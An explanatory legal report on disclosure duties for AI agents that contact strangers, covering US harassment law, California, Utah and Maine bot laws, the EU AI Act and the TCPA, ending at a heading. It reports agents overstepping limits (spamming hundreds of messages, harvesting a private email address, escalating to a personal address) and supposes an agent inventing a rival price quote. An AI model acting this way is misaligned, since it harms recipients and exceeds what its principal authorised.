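# Requiring AI agents to identify themselves when they contact people

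## Agents that contact strangers, and when contact becomes harassment

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or making calls, with little or no human approval of each one. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation that set its goal, and runs on a model or platform that a provider supplies. Many goals involve somebody else, such as a shop that can confirm a price, a journalist who might cover an event, or a landlord who owes money. Whoever the agent contacts is the recipient, who is usually not the agent's user and often never asked to hear from it.

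Lawmakers have mostly responded with disclosure rules. California has restricted undisclosed bots since July 2019, the European Union's AI Act includes a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, and US telephone law restricts calls that use an artificial voice. Some people think it is as acceptable for an agent to write to a stranger as it is for a human representative, provided the agent says what it is and whom it acts for. Critics reply that recipients still have to sort through the messages and refuse the ones they don't want. Others oppose any legal duty to disclose.

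### From a goal to a message

Users typically tell an agent what result they want and leave out the steps. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) call this under-specification and point out that human representatives face it too, since nobody can list in advance everything an agent may and may not do. The writer Mason describes how Aaron Stuyvenberg bought a car with MoltBot, an open-source agent since renamed OpenClaw. Stuyvenberg told it to research fair prices, contact eight to ten dealerships and play their quotes against each other. MoltBot filled in the dealers' contact forms and waited for answers.

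AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, gives AI agents computers, email accounts and open-ended goals. For one week in December 2025, the goal was to do as many "random acts of kindness" as possible. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, the software developer Willison (2025) used the project's records to reconstruct how an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 came to thank Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. The agent found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's address. It entered the address in one session, added a subject line in a second, wrote six paragraphs of thanks in a third and sent the email in a fourth. A person interrupted three times while writing a thank-you note might have given up. The log entries span about six minutes, after which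 the agent recorded the email as its third act of kindness that day and began looking for a fourth.

AI Digest's own project page, *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), reports that by Christmas Day the agents had counted 157 such acts and one confirmed positive response. An AI model wrote that summary, and the page warns that it may contain mistakes, though it quotes the complaints directly. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python language, replied only "Stop." In another case, described in Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), an engineer named Chris Boyd gave OpenClaw access to iMessage. By Boyd's account, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also wrote to random contacts.

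Products differ in how much of a message or call a human reviews beforehand. A user who wants a haircut or a car repair can fill in a form and have Google call several nearby businesses about prices. The user approves the errand, but the system chooses the wording of each call. Anthropic's Claude can send, answer and forward Gmail messages. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox, but there are some risks* notes that Claude asks for approval first by default. The user can switch this off, so a message to a stranger may go out without human review.

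### What an agent can disclose

An agent can tell a recipient that it is an AI (identity disclosure), whom it acts for (principal disclosure) and what its principal told it to achieve (purpose disclosure). Senders often make one of these disclosures without the others.

Knowing that a message comes from an AI lets the recipient decide how to read it and how to test the sender. When an agent named Gaskell pitched a networking event to a reporter at Semafor and said that it was an AI, the reporter asked it for the first 100 digits of pi, then for the names of the other journalists it had approached. Gaskell refused to give the names, calling the list confidential. The reporter then asked for its raw activity logs, a request few people would make of a human publicist, and Gaskell handed over the names.

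A case from Raleigh, North Carolina, shows what a recipient can lose without an AI label. Laura Mack, a tenant behind on rent, received emails signed by her apartment complex that seemed to give her until 30 November to pay, but she was evicted on the 19th. *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mack thought someone in the office had written the emails, and that a leasing agent later blamed the complex's AI. *Raleigh Tenant Gets An Email Saying She Has Until The 30th* (Jennings) reports that the property manager neither confirmed nor denied that an AI wrote the emails, but said they never altered the court's eviction order. If Mack's account is right, she knew the emails were sent on behalf of her complex, but did not know that an AI wrote them, which would have led her to confirm the deadline with a person.

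Principal disclosure tells the recipient whom to deal with, whom to pay or sue, and whom to complain to. Riedl and Desai give the example of a restaurant that would gladly take a booking from a returning customer's agent but wants to turn away bots that resell tables. Knowing whom each agent represents would help the restaurant tell them apart, which knowing only that the caller is an AI would not. Agency law has old rules for representatives who conceal their principals, and some AI services do so on purpose. CarEdge, a car-buying service described in Fortune's *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle down* (2025), has its AI create anonymous email addresses and phone numbers to bargain with dealers. This keeps the buyer's details private and may spare the buyer weeks of sales calls.

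Partial disclosure can also lead people to blame the wrong party or leave them unsure who is responsible. The email to Pike included a notice that it came from an AI system and a link to AI Village, but its signature began with "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw people blaming Anthropic, which supplied the model but had no part in running the experiment. Kgomo's *When the Senders Are Machines* describes an email of September 2026 from "Christopher", an agent on a platform called iLands, offering a memo on how to position a publishing tool. The agent wrote that it was an AI and that "no is a complete answer." Kgomo still could not tell whether a person was using software to get in touch or the software had initiated contact itself, or who would take responsibility for the exchange.

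Purpose disclosure is the rarest kind and sometimes the most useful. In its email to Pike, the agent expressed gratitude but did not mention that it was keeping a tally, or that its instructions counted an act only once the recipient had confirmed appreciating it. A recipient who knows this can judge whether the message is what it appears to be and work out what would end the correspondence. Full purpose disclosure has a disadvantage for the principal, however. A buyer's agent that reveals the highest price it may accept loses its bargaining position.

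### A landlord, a deposit and thirty messages

Suppose a tenant in California moves out and returns the keys. The landlord has 21 days to return the deposit or itemise the deductions, according to Terms.Law's *California Tenant Rights*, but does neither. On day 22 the tenant gives an agent the lease, an email account and a single instruction to get the deposit back. The tenant's claim is sound throughout this example. The amount may also grow, since a court can award a tenant the actual loss plus up to twice the deposit if the landlord acted in bad faith, according to the California Department of Justice's *Know Your Rights Security Deposits*.

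The agent's first message is a demand letter, which is not unusual. LAFLA's *Security Deposit Pro Per Guide* (2022), from a Los Angeles legal aid organisation, says that a tenant may send one by email and typically allows 7 to 14 days before suing in small claims court. The landlord does not answer. Over the next two weeks the agent sends four reminders, bringing the total to five messages. Then it writes daily, and later several times a day, partly to a personal address it found itself, until it has sent thirty messages, all of them polite and accurate.

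Human tenants tend to give up or go to court rather than keep sending reminders, because each reminder takes effort. The Copper Courier's *How a Tempe renter sued her landlord over her security deposit* describes how Joley Hamilton of Arizona disputed her landlord's deductions by email, told him when he had missed the legal deadline, and gave him until the end of the week. She then filed a lawsuit for $58 and won. The agent can send another email with almost no effort, and the tenant's instruction contains no point at which to give up or go to court. Persistence can also get results. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* mentions a reported incident in which an OpenClaw agent escalated a dispute with an insurer, and the insurer reopened an investigation.

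In the first message, principal disclosure matters far more than identity disclosure. A landlord with forty flats cannot refund a deposit without knowing whose it is, but hardly needs to know whether a person or a program wrote the letter. By the fifth message, identity disclosure is useful too, because the landlord can infer that silence will not wear the sender out and that the number of reminders does not show how angry the tenant is. The landlord can also use the tenant's name to bypass the agent, by telephone if necessary. By the thirtieth message, the landlord has known all this for weeks, so repeating the disclosures adds nothing, and any remaining complaint is about the repeated messages.

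### Two wrongs in one federal statute

US federal law has treated anonymous harassing calls and repeated ringing as separate offences since the 1968 Act that created section 223 of title 47 of the US Code, according to the copy kept by the U.S. House of Representatives. In the text published by GovInfo, section 223(a)(1)(C) covers anyone who makes a call or uses a telecommunications device "without disclosing his identity" and with intent to abuse, threaten or harass a specific person. Subparagraph (D) covers making someone's telephone ring repeatedly or continuously with intent to harass. Subparagraph (E) covers repeated calls or communications in which a conversation takes place, made "solely to harass any specific person". Each offence carries a fine, up to two years in prison, or both.

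Older copies of (C) also list an intent to "annoy". Congress removed that word in 2013, according to the amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Obscene or harassing telephone calls in the District of Columbia*. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* of 2025 added an offence concerning intimate images and moved the section's definitions from subsection (h) to (i), but did not change these three offences.

A caller who discloses his identity does not violate (C), but he can still violate (D) or (E), for example by making thirty harassing calls and giving his full name before each one. Concealment is not an offence by itself, because (C) also requires the hostile intent. An anonymous agent that is only trying to recover a deposit or get a lower price on a car does not commit it. It is less clear what an agent would have to disclose. The "his" in "his identity" refers to whoever makes the call, which suggests a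 person. On this reading, "I am an AI assistant" would not be enough, and the agent would have to name the tenant.

For (C) alone, the federal statute defines "telecommunications device" to include software that can originate communications sent over the internet. Congress added that extension in 2006 without an equivalent for (D) or (E), and the general definition excludes interactive computer services. An anonymous email sent to harass can therefore fall under (C), but it is doubtful that thirty signed emails fall under (E). For agents that work by email, the statute covers concealment more clearly than volume. Even with telephone calls, the landlord would struggle to rely on (E), since calls that seek an overdue deposit are hard to describe as made "solely" to harass.

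### Civil harassment, and whose intent counts

The landlord can also seek a court order under state civil law, rather than rely on a prosecution. Section 527.6 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, as quoted by the Tuolumne County Superior Court, defines harassment as unlawful violence, a credible threat of violence, or a "knowing and willful course of conduct" aimed at a particular person that seriously alarms, annoys or harasses that person and serves "no legitimate purpose". The course of conduct must be enough to cause a reasonable person substantial emotional distress, and must actually cause it to the person who asks for the order. A California appeal court repeated both requirements in *Skomal v. Hupp* (2019), in a passage reproduced by Alexi. A course of conduct is a series of acts over a period, "however short", that shows a continuity of purpose (California Legislature, 2013).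 It includes harassing correspondence by any means, such as email, but excludes constitutionally protected activity, according to the text on WomensLaw.

One message is not a series, but five plainly can be, and thirty emails about one deposit clearly show continuity of purpose. The landlord would have more trouble proving the other elements. Recovering a deposit is a legitimate purpose, and the statute sets no number of reminders after which it stops being one. The landlord would have to argue that the later messages served only to wear the reader down, not to inform or to make a claim. The landlord would also have to show substantial emotional distress, which thirty courteous emails would not cause most landlords, though they would be irritating. (Professional debt collectors work under separate limits.) Disclosure is not one of the elements, but it can matter indirectly, because a named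 tenant with a stated claim is less alarming than an unknown sender and the legitimate purpose is easier to see. Full disclosure would therefore probably help the tenant's defence more than the landlord's case in this example.

The remaining requirements are "knowing and willful" conduct and the intent that section 223 requires. The tenant asked for a result and may never have looked at the messages sent. The provider does not know of the landlord. The agent chose the frequency and the second address, but neither statute treats software as capable of intent, and Riedl and Desai warn against equating a software agent with a human one, who can be fined or jailed. Intent was similarly hard to assign at AI Village, where the operators asked for kindness and no person chose to contact Rob Pike.

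One way to close the gap is to treat the agent as the tenant's instrument. The federal definition supports this for (C), since it counts software as a device that somebody uses. But then only the tenant's state of mind matters, and the tenant wanted a refund. Another way is to treat the agent as a representative and ask what it had authority to do. Riedl and Desai set out the doctrine of implied authority, under which a human agent may do whatever it "reasonably understands" the task to require. That would easily cover four reminders, but probably not twenty-nine, some of them sent to a private address. Under Section 223, employers are liable for what an employee or agent does within the scope of the job only if they knew of the conduct and authorised or ratified it, or recklessly disregarded it. Congress wrote that rule with people in mind, and a court might not extend it to software. If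 one did, a tenant who never looked at the emails would be safer than one who read all thirty and let the agent continue.

A complaint can change the tenant's position, but only if it reaches the tenant. The AI Village operators told their agents to stop sending unsolicited email after recipients objected, and from then on the operators could hardly have claimed ignorance of further messages. If the landlord replies "stop" and the agent files the reply without passing it on, the tenant doesn't learn of the objection. To put the tenant on notice, the landlord has to reach the tenant directly, which requires a name and an address where a person reads the messages.

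## What bot-disclosure statutes require

The bot-disclosure laws of California, Utah and Maine concern whether people know they are dealing with a machine, and they mostly apply when the machine is selling something or serving a customer. They would not require the agent to tell the landlord whom it acts for. The European Union's AI Act goes further, and the European Commission reads it as requiring agents to disclose whom they act for.

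### The BOT Act, element by element

California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act, or BOT Act, bans one kind of deception and exempts anyone who discloses that they are using a bot (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1001*, 2018). It does not generally require bots to identify themselves. The act became operative on 1 July 2019, according to the history note in the California Business and Professions Code's *§ 17941* (2018).

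A person violates California's statute only if they use a bot to communicate online with someone in California and intend to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. They must also do this to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication, and the deception must be meant to encourage a commercial purchase or sale or to influence a vote.

Under the Act, a bot is an automated online account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts do not come from a person. An agent with its own email account, like those at AI Village, easily meets the automated part of this definition. An agent that drafts messages for its user to approve probably does not, since a person decides what goes out, although a court might question how much the user decides if they approve drafts by reflex. The definition also applies to the account as a whole, not to each message.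 If an agent sends a tenth of the messages from its user's everyday account, the account is hardly "substantially" automated, even if the agent wrote every word that a particular recipient saw.

The double intent requirement narrows the Act more than any other part of it. Suppose a car buyer's agent writes to a dealer as "Sam", lets the dealer assume that Sam is human, and reports that a rival has offered the same car for $31,000. If the rival made that offer, the buyer has misled the dealer about who is writing but not about the content of the message, so there is no violation. If the agent made the offer up, the content is false too. But the Act requires the person using the bot to have the intent, and a buyer who only asked for a good price may never learn that the agent invented a quote. The landlord would face the same difficulty under the harassment statutes.

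The BOT Act covers both purchases and sales, so it can apply to a buyer's agent as well as a seller's. Messages not meant to prompt a transaction or influence a vote fall outside it, so the thank-you note to Rob Pike would have been lawful under the Act even without its AI notice.

Disclosure removes liability if it is "clear, conspicuous, and reasonably designed to inform" people that they are dealing with a bot. The bill's first version set detailed rules for type size, contrast, and how many seconds a notice had to stay on screen in a video. The enacted law omits those rules and does not require the bot to name its principal or state the purpose of its message. If "Sam" admits to being a bot and still invents the rival offer, the buyer is not liable under this section, though the Act leaves other laws, such as those against fraud, in place.

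### The ten-million threshold, private email and enforcement

The Act defines an "online platform" as a public-facing website or application with at least 10 million monthly US visitors or users. Commentators disagree about the effect of this threshold. *Disclosure requirements*, an anonymous compliance guide, lists smaller platforms as "not covered", while the law firm Perkins Coie instead links the threshold to an exemption for service providers.

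Perkins Coie's reading is more convincing. The section that contains the ban does not use the term "online platform". Apart from its own definition, the term appears only in section 17942(c), under which the Act imposes no duty on the service providers of online platforms, such as web hosts. The ban therefore covers a bot that deceives customers on a small shop's website as well as one that deceives people on a giant social network.

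The definition seems to be left over from an early version of the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018) analysed that version, which required large platforms to let users report suspected bots, investigate each report within 72 hours and send regular reports to the Attorney General. The threshold, then 50 million, determined which platforms had those duties. Legislators later dropped the duties and lowered the threshold but kept the definition.

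The Act probably does not cover private email. It defines "online" as appearing on a public-facing website, web application or digital application, and does not mention email, which arrives in a private inbox. The words "account" and "posts" also suggest that legislators had social media in mind, as does the committee's analysis, which is largely about Twitter and Facebook. Somebody could argue that a webmail service is a public-facing application because anyone can open an account, but then nearly all email would count and "public-facing" would exclude very little. Messages typed into a contact form on a dealer's website, like those MoltBot sent, are a closer case because the form is public but the messages are private.

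The BOT Act names no enforcer and sets no penalty. Prosecutors can use California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers any unlawful business practice. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the Attorney General, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can sue under that law, as can anyone who has lost money or property. Perkins Coie says the Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation and that the BOT Act itself creates no private right of action. A dealer who sold too cheaply because a negotiating service's bot invented a rival offer might therefore have a claim under the competition law, but someone who lost only time would not. Neither law clearly helps against a private individual who uses an agent outside any business.

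### The wider duty that stalled in 2025

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), which Assembly Member Lori Wilson introduced in February 2025, would have replaced this narrow rule with a duty to disclose. As last amended, it applied to anyone who uses a bot "to autonomously communicate with another". They would have had to ensure that the bot disclosed in its first communication that it was a bot and not a human being, answered truthfully when asked whether it was a bot, and did not try to mislead people about it.

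The duty would have applied regardless of intent and whether or not a sale or a vote was involved. A thank-you note, a press pitch and a demand letter would all have needed a disclosure if a reasonable person could have taken the bot for a human. It would still have been unclear whether the law covered email, because the bill kept the phrase "online account or application" and the old definition of "online". The bill also settled who enforces the law by allowing the Attorney General and local government lawyers to seek an injunction or $1,000 per violation.

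Some of these terms came from a committee hearing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) explains that the bill covered only autonomous bots to exempt those with some human oversight. An earlier draft placed the duties on the bot itself. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, worried that the bill's definitions might seem to treat bots as persons, and Wilson agreed to put liability on the people who develop and deploy bots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected on free-speech grounds to a disclosure duty that also covered bots that deceived no one.

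The Assembly passed the bill 77 to 2 in June 2025, and a Senate committee approved it 13 to 0 in July, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). It then went to the Senate Appropriations Committee's suspense file, which holds bills that would cost the state money until the committee decides which may proceed. On 29 August 2025 the committee held it "under submission", which kept it there without a vote of the full Senate. LegiScan shows no later action, the two-year session ended in August 2026, and the BOT Act still has its 2018 wording. A committee can hold a bill without giving reasons, so the hold is weak evidence that senators disliked the duty itself.

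### A right to reach a human, but only in customer service

California passed a chatbot disclosure law in 2026 in response to a different complaint. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) opens with the observation that chatbots have become more common "and everybody hates them". It focuses more on customers being unable to get past chatbots to reach a person than on chatbots being mistaken for people. It quotes one company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately.

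Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) sets no starting date, so the law should take effect on 1 January 2027 under California's usual rule. It bars businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue from representing a customer service chatbot as human. They must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled.

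A customer who asks for a human during business hours must be able to get one. The business has to make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or else to schedule an appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep any later wait under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

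Little of this helps someone who receives unsolicited contact from an agent. The law does not cover a start-up's sales agent, because the company is too small, or a private user's agent, because no business is involved. It might cover a very large retailer's agent that writes to shoppers, since its definition of a customer service chatbot includes service to "prospective" customers. But it identifies customers by their account address, which suggests people who already deal with the company. The 15-minute limit also does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. Still, AB 1609 gives people something to ask for once they know they are talking to a machine, while the BOT Act and AB 410 only deal with letting them know.

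### When a business has to disclose

Under the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a supplier that uses generative AI to interact with someone in connection with a consumer transaction must disclose this if the person asks. The question must be "clear and unambiguous", so "Am I talking to a human?" would qualify, but a remark that the replies seem oddly quick would not. Licensed professionals must disclose the use of AI at the start if it handles a high-risk matter such as medical or financial advice.

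Such a rule only helps people who already suspect they are dealing with an AI. Laura Mack thought someone in the office had written her emails, so she had no reason to ask. Utah softens the problem with a safe harbour that protects a business from penalties for failing to disclose if its AI identifies itself at the outset and throughout the interaction. This gives careful companies a reason to volunteer the information, but a company that gains from confusion can still wait to be asked. Each violation can cost up to $2,500.

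The Utah Code also bars a business from defending itself by arguing that generative AI made the unlawful statement or carried out the unlawful act, at least under the consumer laws that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces. California's BOT Act has no such clause, which matters because the Act requires two kinds of intent.

The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) forbids using a chatbot "or any other computer technology" in trade and commerce with a consumer in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking that it is human, unless the consumer receives a clear and conspicuous notice. The rule applies even if the consumer doesn't ask, regardless of what the business intended or whether the content was true. A leasing office in Maine that let software write emails like Mack's would probably have had to label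 them, if a court treated renting out flats as trade. Breaches fall under the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act.

Laws on companion chatbots, which maintain a relationship with users over many conversations, also require repeated notices. California's SB 243 requires a notice that the software is not human and further notices to users the company knows are minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Regulations Approved by California Gov. Newsom* (2025). Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025). The law addresses the risk that people who chose to open an app will forget what they are talking to, which is a different problem from receiving an unexpected email from a stranger.

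These are all state laws, and federal law prevails where the two conflict, so Congress could displace them with a statute requiring more disclosure or less. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a proposal by two US senators would have required more. Call-centre agents would have had to disclose immediately where they were or whether they were AI, and transfer customers to a US call centre on request. The committee said such federal efforts had not succeeded as of June 2026.

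### Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act

The European rule applies to the company that makes or markets the AI system. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers must ensure that AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" are designed so that those people are informed they are interacting with an AI system. This duty applies even if nothing is being sold, the recipient is not a consumer, and nobody meant to deceive.

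The duty in Article 50(1) of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, was published less than two weeks earlier and amended the Act, but it did not postpone this duty. The duty's wording is unchanged in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, which copies the consolidated text of 27 July. The amendments did give providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with a separate obligation, in Article 50(2), to put machine-readable marks on synthetic content.

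The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) provide most of what is known about how the duty applies to agents. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission counts an agent as covered if it can interact with people during tasks such as making bookings, managing correspondence or negotiating, even when the agent starts the exchange. Email counts, and the Commission gives the example of an agent's email with an AI label at the top.

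Providers often cannot know in advance whom an agent will write to. The Commission says they should then build and instruct it to identify itself as an AI wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely, including a person who represents a company. The duty still applies if a system is released under an open-source licence, but not to someone who publishes only a component of an AI system. It may be debatable whether a tool like OpenClaw, which people install and connect to a model themselves, is a complete system or only a component.

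The European Commission exempts AI-written text from Article 50(1) if people have properly reviewed it and sent it as the main correspondents, but warns that merely being able to intervene is not enough. The approval setting in Claude's Gmail feature could therefore determine whether an email needs a label. The person writing to the recipient is plausibly the user if they read and approve each draft, but the agent is plausibly the writer if the user switches approval off.

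Disclosure is not required when it is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission wants to limit this exception to cases where there is almost no doubt, such as a coding assistant that only professional developers can use. It rejects the argument that everybody now knows chatbots exist, because knowing this does not help people recognise one. An agent that writes fluent email to strangers can hardly rely on the exception.

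One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, partly because people stop noticing banners they see constantly. The European Commission expects reminders where the risk of misleading someone is greater, as in legal assistance or complaints handling, and a truthful answer whenever a person asks whether they are dealing with an AI. Some disclosures are not enough on their own, including a line in the terms and conditions, invisible metadata, and the word "assistant", which could also describe a human secretary.

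National authorities and the EU's AI Office supervise the rule, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized firms, whichever is lower). On paper, that gives a large provider far more reason to comply than a $2,500 penalty in California or Utah. As of early December 2026, the duty had applied for only four months.

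### Thirty emails about a deposit

The tenant's agent could sign all thirty emails to the landlord as a human called Sam without violating the BOT Act. The tenant is asking for a refund, which does not encourage a purchase or sale. The claim is true, so nobody is deceiving the landlord about the content of the emails. The emails also may not count as "online" under the Act.

If AB 410's definition had covered email, the bill would have changed only the first email, sent on day 22. The agent would have had to say in that email that it was a bot, and to answer honestly if the landlord asked about it later.

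Utah's and Maine's laws, like AB 1609, protect consumers who deal with businesses, whereas here a tenant's agent is contacting a landlord. Under the bill, a property company with revenue above $500 million that used a chatbot to answer tenants who wanted their deposits back might well have to disclose the chatbot and offer a human. The bill's author mentioned housing services as one area where people cannot get through to anyone. A tenant's agent has no duty under any of these laws, even if the landlord asks it directly whether it is a machine.

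If the flat is in Lisbon, the tenant still owes the landlord no disclosure, because Article 50(1) binds providers. But the provider should have built the agent to put a clear AI label in its first email, and "Ana's assistant" under the signature would not be enough. The European Commission might also expect a reminder during the thirty messages, if it regards a deposit dispute as close enough to legal assistance or complaints handling. If the tenant had read and sent each email personally, no label would be necessary.

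The agent would also have to name Ana. Article 50(1) is the only one of these rules that requires an agent to disclose its principal, and only under the Commission's interpretation. The article itself requires that people be informed that they are interacting with an AI system, and the guidelines' section on the content of a notice likewise concerns the system's artificial nature. The duty to disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting" appears in the guidelines' paragraph on agents, where the Commission justifies it by the need for accountability. A provider whose agents disclose only that they are AI could argue in court that it had complied with the legislation.

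A provider can follow the Commission's guidelines in full without giving the landlord a way to reach Ana. The Commission does not ask agents to give an address or telephone number, so the landlord's replies may still go to an inbox that only the agent reads. An older California rule on automatic dialling devices is stricter. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a live voice must give the name, address and telephone number of any business behind the call before a recording plays.

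## What United States rules on AI-voiced calls require

In the United States, an AI agent that phones a stranger is subject to an older and stricter law than one that sends an email. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) prohibits many calls made with an artificial or recorded voice unless the recipient agreed beforehand. The caller must also say who is responsible for the call. The Act does not require the caller to mention AI, so a call can be lawful even if the recipient believes the voice is human. Disclosing that the voice is artificial does not make an otherwise unlawful call lawful.

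### Consent before the call

Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024) quotes the Act's two main prohibitions. One bars calls to home lines "using an artificial or prerecorded voice to deliver a message" without the recipient's prior express consent, with some exceptions. The other bars non-emergency calls that use such a voice to reach mobile phones and certain other numbers, such as emergency lines, without that consent.

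The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) covers mobile phones and non-business landlines, but not business landlines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts*. An agent therefore doesn't need consent to call a hair salon's landline and ask about prices, but it does if the salon's only number is a mobile. Consumer groups quoted in Common Dreams' *'The Risk Here Is Severe'* describe the mobile rule as one of the few TCPA protections for small businesses, many of which have to answer every call in case it is a customer.

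Since 1992 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone services, has treated people who knowingly give out their number as having consented to calls at that number, unless they say otherwise. A caller who uses an artificial voice to sell something, however, must have the recipient's consent in writing, as Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) explains.

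A recipient can sue for $500 per unlawful call, or for the actual loss if that is greater. A court can triple the award if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly, but the basic $500 does not depend on intent. A principal who never learned what the agent did therefore has a weaker defence than under harassment law or the BOT Act.

The Act restricts text messages much less. It covers automatic dialling systems as well as artificial voices, and the FCC counts a text as a robocall if such a system sent it. But the Supreme Court held in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) that an automatic dialling system must use a random or sequential number generator. An agent that looks up one landlord's number and texts it uses neither such a generator nor an artificial voice. The messages that OpenClaw sent through Chris Boyd's iMessage account probably needed no consent under the TCPA.

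In a pending petition, Joe Shields has asked the FCC to classify a texting system as an autodialler if a "perfunctory" person merely clicks "send" on thousands of messages an hour, according to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026). Even if the FCC agrees, a system that texts people from a chosen list may fall outside the Supreme Court's definition of an autodialler.

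### Why an AI voice is "artificial"

In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. The call suggested that they skip the primary and "save" their votes for the general election, according to KSAT's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). On 8 February the FCC (2024) announced a unanimous ruling that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the TCPA. The ruling took effect immediately and gave state attorneys general a new basis for pursuing people who use cloned voices in scams.

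Kelley Drye's *FCC Declares TCPA Restrictions Apply to AI-Generated Calls* explains that the FCC focused on AI's ability to simulate a human voice. The agency concluded that the restrictions cover technologies that resemble human voices or generate call content with a prerecorded voice. It also declined to exempt systems that supposedly offer the equivalent of a live agent. Callers therefore need consent to use an AI agent, even one that converses fluently, just as they do to play a recording.

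The restrictions apply even when a live agent operates the artificial voice and makes it appear that he or she is speaking, according to Inside Global Tech. A tenant who types every sentence and has software speak it in a clone of their own voice is still making an artificial-voice call.

Callers who use AI voices had to comply with the TCPA's existing requirements from the day of the ruling, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024). They must get consent where the Act requires it, identify the person or entity responsible for the call at the start of the message, and give a telephone number during or after it. If the call advertises or sells something, they must also provide an automated way to opt out.

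Federal telephone law requires an AI caller to say whom it is calling for (principal disclosure) but not that it is an AI (identity disclosure), which is roughly the reverse of the BOT Act. An AI calling a landlord for a tenant satisfies the federal identification rule if it opens with the tenant's full name and the reason for the call, even if it lets the landlord assume that a friend or lawyer is speaking.

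The telephone-number part of that rule may change. In October 2025, the FCC's three commissioners unanimously proposed amending it and several other TCPA rules, according to Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling*. The FCC had not settled the matter by September 2026, when it released a draft order on other questions from the same consultation. The number may be more useful than the name to someone who receives a call from an agent, because they can use it to reach whoever is responsible.

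### The stalled proposal for an AI announcement

In a notice adopted on 7 August 2024, six months after its ruling, the FCC (2024) sought comment on two proposed disclosure duties for AI-generated calls and texts. When asking for consent to artificial-voice calls or autodialled texts, callers would have had to say that these might contain AI-generated content (*FCC Sets October Comment Deadlines on NPRM for AI-Generated Calls and Texts*, 2024). Callers using an AI-generated voice would also have had to disclose this on the call itself.

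The first duty addressed a weakness in consent. Somebody who agreed years ago to "artificial or prerecorded" calls from a clinic probably expected a recorded appointment reminder, and might have refused an agent that asks questions and argues with the answers. The second would have helped people judge the call as it happened, whether they had consented or their number was exempt from the consent rule. The FCC argued that an announcement would let people identify and avoid calls with a greater risk of fraud, but this works only when callers comply, and a fraudster who already ignores the consent rule has little reason to obey a disclosure rule. The better argument for the announcement is that people who receive lawful calls may want to know whether they are talking to someone who can make a decision.

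The American Association of Political Consultants, a bipartisan trade group, opposed the proposal, calling it "overly broad" and saying it would hamper efforts to raise voter turnout, according to Bloomberg Law's *Political Consultants Fight FCC Move to Restrict AI Robocalls* (2024). The group said it opposed fraudulent and misleading robocalls, but it objected to labelling every AI-generated call regardless of content. The objection depends on people hanging up on honest calls once they hear the label. If they do, the label costs campaigns money, but the hang-ups also show that recipients care whether a call is AI-generated.

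In the same notice, the FCC (2024) proposed an exemption for people with speech or hearing disabilities who use AI to communicate by telephone. It wanted to make it easier to use AI to improve telephone access for people with disabilities. Without an exemption, the February ruling is broad enough to cause problems for someone who uses a synthetic voice to call a stranger's mobile phone.

The FCC has neither adopted nor formally abandoned the plan, which is dormant as of December 2026. The FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026), published in August, records no step after the comment period closed on 25 October 2024 and gives the next action as "undetermined". It lists the proposal under long-term actions, the heading for rules that agencies do not expect to act on within a year. The entry also cites Executive Order 14179, President Trump's January 2025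 order on removing barriers to American AI development, which suggests that a new duty on callers is not a priority.

### What courts can do with the 2024 ruling

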